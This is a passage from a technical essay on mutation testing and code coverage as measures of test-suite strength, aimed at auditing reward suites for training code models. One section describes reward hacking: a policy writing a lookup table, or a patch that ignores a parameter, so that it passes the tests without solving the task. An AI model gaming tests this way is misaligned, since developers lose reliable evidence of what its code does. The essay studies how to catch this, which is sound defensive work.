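Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, design mutation operators that don't generate redundant mutants in the first place. For example, if a test already distinguishes `==` from the constant False, running other variants that fail on the same inputs takes time and adds no information.

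### Cost, and scores from a sample

Coverage needs one run of the test suite, whereas mutation testing may need one run per mutant. Kushigian and colleagues generated 1.19 million mutants from 19 Java projects with under a million lines of code. The extra runs take negligible time for a short Python function. But if we assume, for illustration, 100 mutants per task and 30 seconds per run, the 2,438 repository tasks in SWE-Gym would take about 2,030 machine-hours.

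A tool can speed up mutation testing in several ways without changing the result. It can stop testing a mutant at the first failing test and skip any test that never reaches the changed code. Stopping early helps little with equivalent mutants, because no test fails on them. The tool can also put all the mutants into one program with a switch that selects among them, so that it compiles only once. Offutt and Untch report that this technique is up to ten times faster than interpreting each mutant separately. Since the mutants are independent, many machines can share the work.

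Other methods reduce the work by estimating the score. *Contextual Predictive Mutation Testing* (2023) presents a language model that predicts in about 30 milliseconds whether a test will kill a mutant, without running either. Its accuracy is a little over 60% on hard-to-detect mutants, which matter most in an audit, so a developer would still need to run the tests before relying on its predictions.

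Random sampling is simpler and easier to analyse. Suppose the suite kills a share m of a large set of mutants, and the tool runs a random sample of n. In about 95% of samples, the sample score falls within

m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The interval is widest when m is one half, at ±9.8 percentage points with 100 mutants, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±1 with 9,604. The formula doesn't depend on program size, so a sample of 1,000 is as informative for a million mutants as for 50,000. The formula approximates the distribution of sample scores by a normal curve. Gopinath and colleagues also derive a looser bound without that approximation, which gives ±7 points for 1,000 mutants.

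In a test of the theory on Apache Commons Math, a Java library with 122,484 mutants and a true score of 74.03%, 95% of 100,000 samples of 1,000 mutants scored between 71.3% and 76.7%. Putting m = 0.74 into the formula gives almost exactly this range. Across 158 Java projects, the average error was 2.56 points for samples of 100 mutants and 0.62 points for samples of 1,000.

The interval covers only sampling error. A random sample contains equivalent and redundant mutants in about the same proportions as the full set, so even a precise estimate reproduces any distortion they cause in the full score.

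### A perfect score and two wrong programs

Mutation testing uses small changes because of two assumptions that go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch complex ones.

Budd and colleagues formally state assumptions under which a perfect score would prove a program correct. Let P be the program under test and Φ the set of programs close to P. If a competent programmer wrote P, then either P is correct or some program Q in Φ is. Suppose that P passes the suite, and that the suite distinguishes P from every program in Φ that behaves differently. If P were wrong, the correct program Q would give a different output from P on at least one test. Q's output would be right, so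 P would fail that test. But P passes every test, so it must be correct.

The set Φ is usually too large to test, so testers use a small subset, the mutants. The coupling effect allows them to do this. Budd and colleagues prove it for a restricted class of decision-table programs, but whether it holds for ordinary programs is an empirical question.

In this argument, P is the program whose correctness is in doubt. But when a developer audits a reward suite, the mutants come from the reference solution, which the developer already trusts, and the doubtful programs are the ones the policy will write later. For the hypothesis to apply to those programs, a wrong one would usually have to be a slightly altered version of the reference, or at least tests that reject slightly altered versions would have to reject it too.

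Suite B, with its adjusted score of 100%, accepts two programs that show how this can fail. One has 200 in place of 400 on line 1, so it wrongly returns True for 200, 600, 1000, 1400, 1800 and 2200. The mutation tool missed this small change to the reference only because its operator added one to each divisor. An operator that also halves the divisors would generate three more mutants. Changing 100 to 50 gives an equivalent mutant, because a year divisible by 50 but not by 100 is never divisible by 4, so the function returns False for it anyway. Suite B fails to kill the other two. One has 200 in place of 400, and the other has 2 in place of 4, which makes it wrong for years such as 2022. Suite B's adjusted score would fall to 10/12, or 83%, and the survivors would prompt someone to add tests for 1800 and 2022. More operators can fix such gaps, but they also produce more mutants to run.

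The other program is a lookup:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y in (2000, 2024)
```

The lookup passes all four tests in suite B but is wrong for 580 of the 2400 years, which is every leap year except two. No operator that makes one small change to the reference will produce it. Mutating the lookup doesn't reveal the error either, because suite B kills all five mutants made by replacing `in` with `not in`, adding one to either constant, or returning always True or always False. The suite's mutation score is 100% on both the reference and this lookup, which ignores the leap-year rule.

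A test for 2028 would reject this lookup, but a lookup with 2028 in its list would pass. If a suite stores expected values and doesn't cover the whole input domain, some lookup will pass every test and be wrong elsewhere, whatever the mutation score. Unlike an honest programmer, a policy rewarded for passing tests has an incentive to write such a lookup if it can see the expected values or learn to guess them. The most concerning wrong programs in training may therefore be far from the reference, because they are shaped by the tests rather than the task's logic.

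Many wrong programs lie between these extremes. The pandas patch that passed every test in SWE-Gym while ignoring the parameter `into` was presumably not a one-token edit of the reference fix. But if the reference handles `into` in its own statement, a mutant that deletes that statement would probably have survived the same tests, and a developer looking at the survivors would have seen the gap before training. A mutant can expose a missing check even when the policy's program looks nothing like it, provided that both give wrong results on the same inputs.

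## Whether small artificial changes stand in for real faults

A mutation score is a useful measure of a test suite only if tests that kill mutants also tend to catch real bugs. To check this, researchers take bugs that programmers have already fixed and look for mutants killed by the tests that expose those bugs.

### Planting errors to count the real ones

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM described a way to estimate how many errors remain in a program, which testers now call error seeding. The tester plants S known errors and runs the tests, which find s of the planted errors and n real ones. If the tests find both kinds at the same rate, then s/S = n/N, where N is the total number of real errors, and therefore

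N ≈ nS/s

Suppose the tester plants 50 errors, and the tests find 40 of them along with 12 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is 12 × 50/40 = 15, which would leave three not yet found.

The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to detect. If the tests find 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, a program with 30 real errors produces the same counts, with 18 still undetected. The tester cannot tell these cases apart. Taking a mutation score of 80% to mean that the suite catches 80% of bugs makes the same assumption about mutants.

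### The coupling hypothesis

The coupling effect is a less demanding assumption. It requires only that a test suite that kills nearly all mutants also catches most real bugs, even if the mutants are much easier to detect.

Early experiments tested this on faults made by combining mutants. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, cite a 1992 study by Offutt that supported the idea that tests that detect simple faults also detect combinations of them. The leap-year function behaves this way. Combining two of its ten non-equivalent mutants from different lines gives 33 programs. Suite B, which kills all ten mutants, also kills all 33 combinations. Suite A kills 30. The three that survive behave exactly like the mutant that returns False on line 3, which Suite A also misses, so they reveal no new gap in the suite.

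One of these three has `!=` in place of `==` on both line 2 and line 3. Suite A kills either change on its own but misses the two together. The first change sends the year 1900 to line 3, where the second change makes the function return False, the correct answer, instead of True. For 2023, the function returns False at line 2, so it never reaches the second change.

One change can easily cancel another's effect here because the function has only two possible outputs. If a function has k possible outputs and a second change replaces a wrong output with one of the other k − 1 at random, it restores the right answer with probability 1/(k − 1). That is 100% for k = 2 and about 0.1% for k = 1,000. If several tests detect the first change, the second has to restore the right answer in all of them to hide it. Real changes aren't random, so this argument makes coupling plausible but doesn't prove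 it.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations* (2014), doubt that results about combined mutants apply to real bugs. The experiments cover the whole range of possible combinations, but programmers' mistakes probably produce a much narrower range of programs, close in meaning to the correct one. A suite could catch 90% of all combinations while most real bugs were among the 10% it missed.

### The size of real fixes

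Most mutation operators change one token (such as a name, operator or constant), but bug fixes change more on average. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce took the revision histories of more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, trained a classifier to pick out the bug fixes, and counted the tokens in each change. The average change in a bug fix involved 4.2 tokens in C and Java, 4.4 in Python and 4.5 in Haskell. On their measure, which averages the tokens added and removed, only 30% of the changes in C and 19% in Python involved one token or less. In an earlier study that they cite, 21% of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were single-token mistakes.

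The classifier was correct about 79% of the time, so some of the edits counted as fixes were of other kinds. This probably matters little, because bug fixes and other edits were almost the same size. The averages may understate how much fixes differ from mutants, since a fix that edits several places counts as several changes.

A bug can still be coupled to a mutant that looks nothing like it. If a programmer writes only `return y % 4 == 0`, leaving out two lines of the leap-year function, the program behaves exactly like the mutant that returns True on line 2, so any test that kills the mutant also catches the bug. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* points out that techniques for making realistic faults usually measure realism by the text of the code, for example by the number of tokens changed. That may be the wrong criterion for faults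 meant to evaluate tests.

### Equal detection rates in one program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared how easily tests detect mutants and real faults. Their main program was Space, 5,905 lines of C from the European Space Agency, with 38 real faults found during testing and operation. They created mutants by changing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, and ran a tenth of them. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

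These mutants would have worked well for error seeding, which estimates the total number of real faults from the share of seeded faults that tests detect. An average suite found about 29 of the 38 real faults and 75% of the mutants, which gives an estimate of 29/0.75, or about 39 real faults.

The results were different for seven smaller C programs with faults that people had written by hand. In one program, Replace, the suites detected 93% of the mutants but only 67% of the faults. The gap averaged 22 percentage points across the seven. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-written faults are harder to detect than real ones, and that mutants are the better substitute. But the researchers who collected the hand-written faults had discarded every one that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the total, and another 18% as too hard to detect. This selection could account for much of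 the difference, as Gopinath and colleagues also argue.

The evidence about real faults comes from a single program. Equal average detection rates for mutants and real faults also don't show that the two are coupled, because one group of tests might kill most of the mutants while a different group catches most of the faults.

### Matching individual bugs to mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, looked at 357 bugs individually. The bugs came from five open-source Java programs and became the core of Defects4J. Each had a buggy version, a fixed version that differed only by the fix, and at least one triggering test, which fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The procedure was as follows:

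1. Mutate the classes that the fix changed, starting from the fixed version.
2. Run the developers' tests on the mutants, without the triggering tests.
3. Add one triggering test and run the suite again.
4. If the triggering test kills a mutant that the other tests missed, count the bug as coupled to that mutant.

Starting from the fixed version makes this similar to auditing a reward suite with mutants of its reference solution.

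| Result | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to a mutant from common operators | 262 | 73% |
| Would need a stronger or new operator | 32 | 9% |
| No suitable operator | 63 | 18% |

Coverage accounts for part of the 73%. Some bugs had more than one triggering test, so there were 480 comparisons of a suite with and without such a test. In 222 of them, the triggering test reached new statements, and it killed additional mutants in 94% of those cases. In the other 258, the suite already executed the same statements, and the triggering test killed additional mutants in 59% of cases. Tests that added no coverage killed two additional mutants on average, compared with 28 for tests that did. The 59% is the more relevant figure for suites that already have nearly full coverage.

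Just and colleagues found that the test that catches a bug also kills a mutant. But a developer who sees that mutant survive may write a different test, one that kills the mutant but misses the bug. Suppose a suite checks only 1900, 2023 and 2024, and a programmer writes `y % 800 == 0` on line 1 of the leap-year function. The program is then wrong for 400, 1200 and 2000. A test on 1200 catches the bug and also kills the mutant that returns False on line 1, which the suite had missed, so the bug counts as coupled. A test on 1600 kills the same mutant without catching the bug, as do tests on two of the other five years that can be used to kill it.

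Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard on 144 bugs from Defects4J. They mutated only the lines that each fix had changed. They counted a mutant as strongly coupled to a bug if it failed exactly the tests that expose the bug, and for the same reasons. About 51% of the bugs had at least one such mutant, but only 9.9% of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled. The second figure depends heavily on the choice of operators, since one operator, which replaces a method's return value, produced 58% of the mutants. Gay and Salahirad estimate that dropping the operators with the weakest coupling would remove 81% of the mutants and still leave a varied set of strongly coupled ones.

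### High-priority bugs at Google

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Google uses to show surviving mutants to programmers during code review, and its effects. When a programmer submits a change, the tool mutates the changed lines that tests already cover, creating at most one mutant per line. It reports up to seven survivors per file, and the programmer can either add tests to kill them or mark them as not useful. By 2021 the tool had generated almost 15 million mutants.

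Programmers wrote more new tests for files where mutants had been shown more often, and a smaller share of the new mutants in those files survived. The number of new tests did not rise in the same way for comparison files, where programmers saw only coverage reports. Projects choose whether to use the mutation testing tool, so teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go that Google programmers had fixed in the previous six months. They generated nearly 400,000 mutants on the lines that each fix affected, in both the buggy and the fixed versions. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the tests missed that mutant in the buggy version but detected it in the fixed version, where the programmer had added tests for the bug. About 70% of the bugs (1,043) were coupled to a mutant. Existing tests covered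 the code around these bugs, so a coverage report would not have prompted anyone to add a test.

The figure comes from a different company's code, in several languages, and is close to Just and colleagues' 73%. It may be somewhat too high, because Just and colleagues removed unrelated edits from each fix, whereas Google's fixes stayed as submitted, and the median fix affected 46.5 lines. If a fix included a small new feature and a test for it, that test could kill a mutant unrelated to the bug.

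The experiment also used more mutants than programmers would see, because the tool normally makes one per line. Petrović and colleagues found that the mutants on a line usually either all die or all survive. One per line may therefore be enough to draw attention to a gap in the tests, even if it isn't enough to calculate a score.

### Bugs that no mutant resembles

Just and colleagues inspected the 63 bugs for which they could find no suitable operator.

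| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 37 | the fix rewrote the algorithm |
| Extra code | 7 | a special case that returned too early |
| Wrong but similar method | 5 | `getPct` in place of `getCumPct` |
| Numerical error | 4 | a product that wrongly comes out as zero |
| Check that exists elsewhere | 4 | code that read a possibly missing value directly |
| Misuse of a library | 3 | lookup keys of a type without reliable comparison |
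| Specific wrong constant | 3 | one wrong Unicode character in a table |

In the numerical example, the buggy code used `u * v == 0` to check whether u or v was zero. If they are 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 overflows to 0, so the check wrongly succeeds for two large numbers. The fix is `u == 0 || v == 0`, where `||` means "or". Tests with the pairs (0, 5), (5, 0) and (3, 5) kill every mutant of the fixed code that changes a `==` to `!=`, changes "or" to "and", or drops half of the condition. The buggy code also passes all three tests, because exposing the bug takes a test with large numbers, which killing these mutants doesn't require.

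Petrović and colleagues inspected a random 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs. They judged that a stronger version of an existing operator would help with 14, and a new operator with 13. They found no obvious operator for the other 23, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or a protocol specification. If the sample is representative, about 14% of all 1,502 bugs had no obvious operator, compared with 18% in the study by Just and colleagues. Many of the 13 bugs that needed a new operator involved a wrong variable or method name. Operators that swap names exist, but they can quadruple the number of mutants.

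Whether mutants reveal an omitted feature depends on which program the tool mutates. Google's tool mutates the programmer's own code, so it can't produce mutants of code the programmer forgot to write. An audit of a reward suite mutates the reference solution, which contains the feature, so a surviving mutant can reveal the missing test, as with the pandas parameter.

If a faulty program contains code that the reference lacks, there is nothing in the reference to mutate. Tests with a perfect mutation score can therefore still pass a program like the leap-year function with an extra line for years after 2100.

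Misread requirements are even harder to catch if the mistake is in the reference. Suppose someone writing a training task believes that every fourth year is a leap year, writes the reference that way, and generates the expected values from it. The test suite will wrongly require True for 1900. It could kill every non-equivalent mutant of this reference and still reject all correct programs. As Petrović and colleagues put it, mutation testing can help assess whether a program implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

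### Mutants written by language models

One response is to make mutants more like real bugs. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) reports using TBar, a tool that repairs bugs by filling in templates, to create mutants. TBar produced 14% more couplings with real faults than PIT and 3% more than Major, two standard mutation tools for Java. Just and colleagues used Major, so the improvement over their mutants would be small.

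Language models aren't limited to a fixed list of templates, and they can change several lines at once. Researchers still need a way to decide whether the resulting mutants are any better. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures the share of mutants that are coupled to real bugs, and whether the tests that trigger a bug also kill the mutants. It also uses the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on a bug with those that fail on a mutant:

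Ochiai = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the bug × tests that fail on the mutant)

The coefficient is 0 if no test fails on both programs and 1 if exactly the same tests fail. The buggy program `return y % 4 == 0` fails only the test for 1900 in suite B. The mutant with `!=` on line 2 fails the tests for 1900 and 2024, so its coefficient is 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71. The mutant with 101 in place of 100 fails only the test for 1900, so its coefficient is 1, even though it is also wrong for 404, 808, 1212, 1616 and 2020, which the buggy program gets right. A high coefficient therefore means that the two programs are alike on the available tests, which may be too few to separate them.

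*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* doesn't remove equivalent mutants before computing these measures, on the grounds that they are usually a negligible share. That is reasonable for the Java mutants that Kushigian and colleagues examined, but may be less safe for mutants written by language models, which can rewrite a statement without changing its behaviour.

Model-written mutants also take longer to produce. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares them with mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python. On the HumanEval tasks, mutmut generated 2,841 mutants in 6,806 seconds, or about 2.4 seconds each. Only about 4% met the paper's standard for a useful mutant, so each useful one took 54 seconds. On MBPP the figure was 42 seconds. A model-written mutant took 7 to 12 times as long as one from mutmut, but the paper reports that enough were useful to make the time per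 useful mutant lower. On HumanEval, that would require at least 31% to 53% of the model-written mutants to be useful, depending on how slow the model is. Developers with slow tests would benefit most, since each useless mutant requires a run of the suite. But a mutant can meet this standard without resembling any bug that a programmer or a policy would write.

### Bugs in code that models write

The real bugs in these coupling studies came from human-written software, and the mutation operators imitate human slips such as writing `<` for `<=`. Language models may make different mistakes. Studies of model-written code and tests still rely on mutants, and *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs. They may also produce too few defects in algorithms and data structures, the largest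 group of bugs that Just and colleagues could not match with mutants.

A policy may also make mistakes that mutants represent badly, such as the leap-year lookup that returns True only for 2000 and 2024. Adding a test on 2028 to suite B catches the lookup but kills no additional mutants, because suite B already kills every non-equivalent mutant. By Just and colleagues' definition, the lookup isn't coupled to any of them.

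A developer can apply the same procedure to wrong programs written by a policy, removing one test from a suite and recording which wrong programs now pass and which mutants of the reference now survive. If removing tests often lets wrong programs through without letting any mutant survive, mutation scores are a poor guide to whether tests catch that policy's mistakes. The check takes little compute for short functions, but it works only with wrong programs that at least one existing test rejects. Programs like the lookup, which pass the whole suite, would be missing from the sample unless the developer had another way to find them.

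## Whether coverage and mutation scores predict real fault detection

Tests that catch a real bug usually kill some mutant too, but a developer comparing suites needs to know whether the suite with the higher score catches more bugs. Researchers usually study this by collecting many suites, scoring each one, recording whether it catches known bugs, and correlating the scores with bug detection. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the plotted points lie on a rising straight line. On a common scale, a correlation below 0.4 is weak, one from 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and one above 0.7 is strong.

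### Larger suites do better on every count

A suite with more tests usually executes more code, kills more mutants and catches more bugs. Suite size alone can therefore make coverage and mutation scores correlate with bug detection.

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of killing any given mutant and an independent 10% chance of catching a certain bug. A suite of two tests then kills 19% of the mutants on average and catches the bug 19% of the time. For a suite of 20 tests, both figures are 88%. With many independent mutants, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection is 0.69 across an equal mix of two-test and 20-test suites, but zero among suites of the same size. Suite size is a confounder here because it affects both mutation score and bug detection.

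Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to remove this effect by fixing suite size. They took five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. They drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, as far as the number of tests allowed) from each program's tests, for a total of 31,000 suites. For each suite they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter criterion similar to MC/DC.

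Inozemtseva and Holmes measured test suites' effectiveness with mutants, not real bugs. They counted a mutant as equivalent if the program's complete test suite couldn't kill it. This rule labelled 35% of the mutants equivalent in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Kushigian and colleagues checked mutants by hand in other Java programs and found a median of about 3% equivalent, so many of POI's 35% were probably killable. The error doesn't affect correlations with the raw score, the share of non-equivalent mutants a suite kills, because it changes the denominator equally for every suite from the same program.

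Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage correlated moderately to strongly with mutation score, the share of mutants killed, when they ignored suite size. Among suites of equal size, the correlations ranged from negligible to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but makes a poor target. They also describe an experiment by Gligoric and colleagues that supports suite size as an explanation for the correlation. In four large programs, the number of tests alone predicted the mutation score, with correlations from 0.585 to 0.958.

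A regression by Gopinath and other researchers in the same year suggested the opposite. Across about 200 projects with developer-written suites, adding suite size to a model that already included coverage didn't improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that coverage and size may overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects. The studies also differ in that Gopinath compared the complete suites of different projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random parts of one project's suite.

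Results also vary from program to program. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues of two large systems with real development histories. Coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one system and strongly in the other, and the number of tests correlated weakly in one and strongly in the other.

### Real bugs, and the top of the scale

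Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied 231 Java bugs from Defects4J and 68 C bugs from CoREBench in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* For each bug, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones. They then drew 10,000 suites of varying size, up to 20% of the pool, and another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes between 2.5% and 50%. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test in the suite failed because of it.

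When test suite size varied, most of the correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. This agrees with Just and colleagues, who found a significant correlation without controlling for size. Among suites of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

Papadakis and colleagues suggest that most mutants have little to do with any particular bug. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the bug, with an Ochiai coefficient of 0.9 or more. But fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like real bugs. A mutation score gives every mutant equal weight, so the few that resemble a particular bug hardly affect it.

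High mutation scores were still useful. At each fixed suite size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores against all suites of that size. The top suites detected the bug significantly more often for 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. For these bugs, detection improved by an average of 11% in Java and 46% in C. For the top 25% of suites, the improvements were only 8% and 18%.

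Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern with 61 real bugs in four C programs in *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*. Bug detection began to rise significantly only once suites reached fairly high coverage. Of the four criteria compared, ordinary mutation testing caught the most bugs. Most of the 12 earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed also found a highly non-linear relationship between coverage and effectiveness. In one study of very small programs, effectiveness didn't improve until coverage reached 80%.

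Titcheu Chekam and colleagues also avoided assuming, as much earlier research had, that a suite covers about the same share of a buggy program as of the fixed one. That assumption fails for the leap-year function, where tests on 2023 and 2024 fully cover the buggy program `return y % 4 == 0` but exercise only half of the branch outcomes in the correct three-line function.

A relationship that stays flat and then rises steeply also lowers the correlation, because the coefficient measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a suite catches a bug exactly when its score is above 90%. The score then determines detection completely, but the correlation is only 0.52.

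### The case against fixing the size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that holding suite size constant by random sampling also distorts the comparison.

Part of their argument is that developers don't write tests by drawing a fixed number at random. They write tests to exercise a feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, and those aims determine how many tests they write. If a developer adds tests to raise coverage and the new tests catch more bugs, the coverage target worked through the extra tests. Holding size constant then removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can't tell from a drop in the correlation whether size is a confounder or a step in the causal chain. The number of tests is also an arbitrary measure of size, since a developer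 can put ten checks into one test or spread them over ten.

The other part is statistical. For any one bug, a suite either detects it or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the bug and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π × p × (1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. This ceiling is 0.80 when p is 0.5, but it falls to 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Large random suites nearly always include a test that catches the bug, which pushes p towards 1 and the ceiling towards zero.

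Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Closure-100, a bug in a JavaScript compiler. Of the 6,068 tests in its pool, 23 catch the bug. A random 10% of the pool includes at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.56. The table shows the same calculation for three other sizes, along with the correlation Chen and colleagues observed at each size.

| Suite size, as share of pool | Suites that catch the bug | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Observed as share of ceiling |
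|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 55% |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters as the suites grow, but it stays at nearly the same fraction of its maximum possible value. On the usual scale, three of the four correlations would count as weak. The correlation for the same bug was 0.70 when suite size varied between 0 and 20% of the pool.

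Dividing by the ceiling does not work in general, because the true ceiling depends on the exact distribution of the scores. For Lang-51, a bug that only one test in its pool catches, the observed correlation at 10% was 0.62, slightly above the formula's ceiling of 0.58. Lang-51 is also hard to reconcile with the confounder explanation. If the correlation came from suite size alone, fixing the size should have lowered it for every bug, but for Lang-51 it was 0.57 to 0.70 at fixed sizes and only 0.39 when size varied.

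Chen and colleagues propose building suites towards a goal instead. They went through the developers' tests for the same 231 Java bugs in random order, keeping a test only if it covered new code or, in separate runs, only if it killed a new mutant. They stopped when no goals remained, repeated this 100 times per bug, and compared each suite with random suites of the same size. This controls for size without anyone having to choose it.

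Chen and colleagues found that, until coverage was complete, test suites built for coverage caught bugs at least as often as suites of the same size built to kill mutants. Both did better than random suites. Targeting mutants continued to add useful tests after coverage was complete. The best approach at every size was to complete coverage first and then target the surviving mutants. They also reduced suites that already caught a bug. Keeping only enough tests for full coverage lost much of the bug detection, while keeping enough to kill all the same mutants usually preserved it.

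These results support using both measures to decide which test to write next. They are less informative about suites that other people have already written. How researchers assemble suites can also affect the result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), reviewing work on ordinary programs, cites a finding that artificially assembled suites give stronger correlations than original ones.

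### Suites written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, revisited the questions of the 2014 and 2018 studies using test suites written by language models. They selected 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a buggy and a fixed version. They used 11 models from six companies and ran two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of every method and another from the buggy version, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests overall.

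A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one, even if other tests in the suite failed on the fixed version. In a reward suite, a single test that fails on the fixed version would reject correct programs, so a developer would first have to run the tests on the reference solution and remove any that fail.

The researchers calculated each correlation in three ways. For the within-model correlation, they drew 100 methods at random 1,000 times, along with the suites that one model had written for them. Each draw gave one data point, made up of the average score and the share of bugs detected. The pooled correlation combines the draws from all the models. For the between-model correlation, they used one data point for each of the 13 settings, covering all the suites from that setting.

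The table shows the correlations with bug detection for suites written from the fixed code.

| Measure | Pooled | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | 0.863 |
| Covered-only mutation score | 0.511 | 0.493 |

Within single models, the correlations were weak for every measure, and typically below 0.2 for coverage.

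The two highest figures, 0.863 and 0.861, rest on 13 data points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for either runs from 0.59 to 0.96, so we can't tell from these data whether mutation score or branch coverage is the better measure. The interval is calculated as if the points were independent, but two of the models contribute two points each. Zhao and colleagues also calculated each of the five measures in two ways, and these are the highest of the ten resulting coefficients. The table uses the average of the scores for individual methods. The other calculation adds up the killed mutants or covered elements from all methods before dividing, which gives long methods more weight. It lowers the correlation to 0.622 for the raw mutation score, 0.542 for branch coverage and −0.077 for the covered-only score.

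The choice of coverage criterion mattered more for test suites written by language models than in the 2014 study. In that study, the correlations between the three types of coverage were all above 0.9, so the simplest type seemed good enough. In the language models' suites, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 for averages over methods, and the correlation between statement and modified condition coverage fell to 0.32 for totals.

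Suite size mattered little. In the pooled data, the number of tests had a correlation of only 0.03 with the raw mutation score. Its between-model correlation with bug detection was about 0.4, which was not statistically significant. When Zhao and colleagues kept a random 3, 5 or 10 tests from each suite, the between-model correlations with bug detection were 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83 for the raw mutation score, and 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86 for branch coverage.

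They attribute the difference from earlier work to how the suites were built. A model writes tests for one method, and probably writes more when the method has more behaviour to check. In the earlier experiments, suites were drawn from a project-wide pool, so a suite of 100 tests naturally caught more faults than a suite of 10.

Al-Ahmad and colleagues also found no advantage for longer test suites written by language models. In their Python suites, mutation score correlated at −0.31 with the number of tests and −0.39 with the lines of test code. This may be because models write more tests for harder classes, whose mutants are also harder to kill.

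### Why the three correlations differ

The pooled correlation mixes the other two. Suppose the same share s of the variation in both measures lies between models, and each model contributes the same number of draws. Then

pooled = s × between + (1 − s) × within

The pooled correlation is 0.36 if the correlation is 0.86 between models and 0.15 within them, and if the share s is set, for illustration, at 30%. This is close to the 0.385 that Zhao and colleagues observed for branch coverage. If the models had been more alike in skill, s would have been smaller and the pooled correlation lower, even with the same correlations between and within models. A pooled correlation therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included.

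The between-model correlation compares models' average results. Averaging over hundreds of methods cancels most of the chance variation in individual methods, so the averages mostly reflect each model's general skill at writing tests. A more skilled model reaches more branches, kills more mutants and catches more bugs.

Draws of 100 suites from the same model share that model's skill and differ only in which methods they contain. Averaging the suites in a draw reduces the random variation in score and in detection by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same. The within-model figure therefore estimates the correlation between score and detection across individual suites, each with its own method and bug. A value below 0.2 means that a suite's coverage is a very weak predictor of whether it catches the bug in the method it tests.

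This is plausible, because methods differ in how hard their bugs are to expose. A short method with 100% coverage may have a bug that only one unusual input triggers, while a long method with 70% coverage may have a bug that almost any call triggers. The ceiling that Chen and colleagues describe also applies here, since each suite either catches its bug or misses it. But the ceiling stays at 0.58 or higher if a model catches between 10% and 90% of the bugs, so it probably isn't the main reason for values below 0.2.

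### Tests written from buggy code

In the results so far, the models were given the fixed code. When Zhao and colleagues gave them the buggy code instead, coverage of that code correlated only weakly with bug detection, whether the data were pooled or analysed within or between models.

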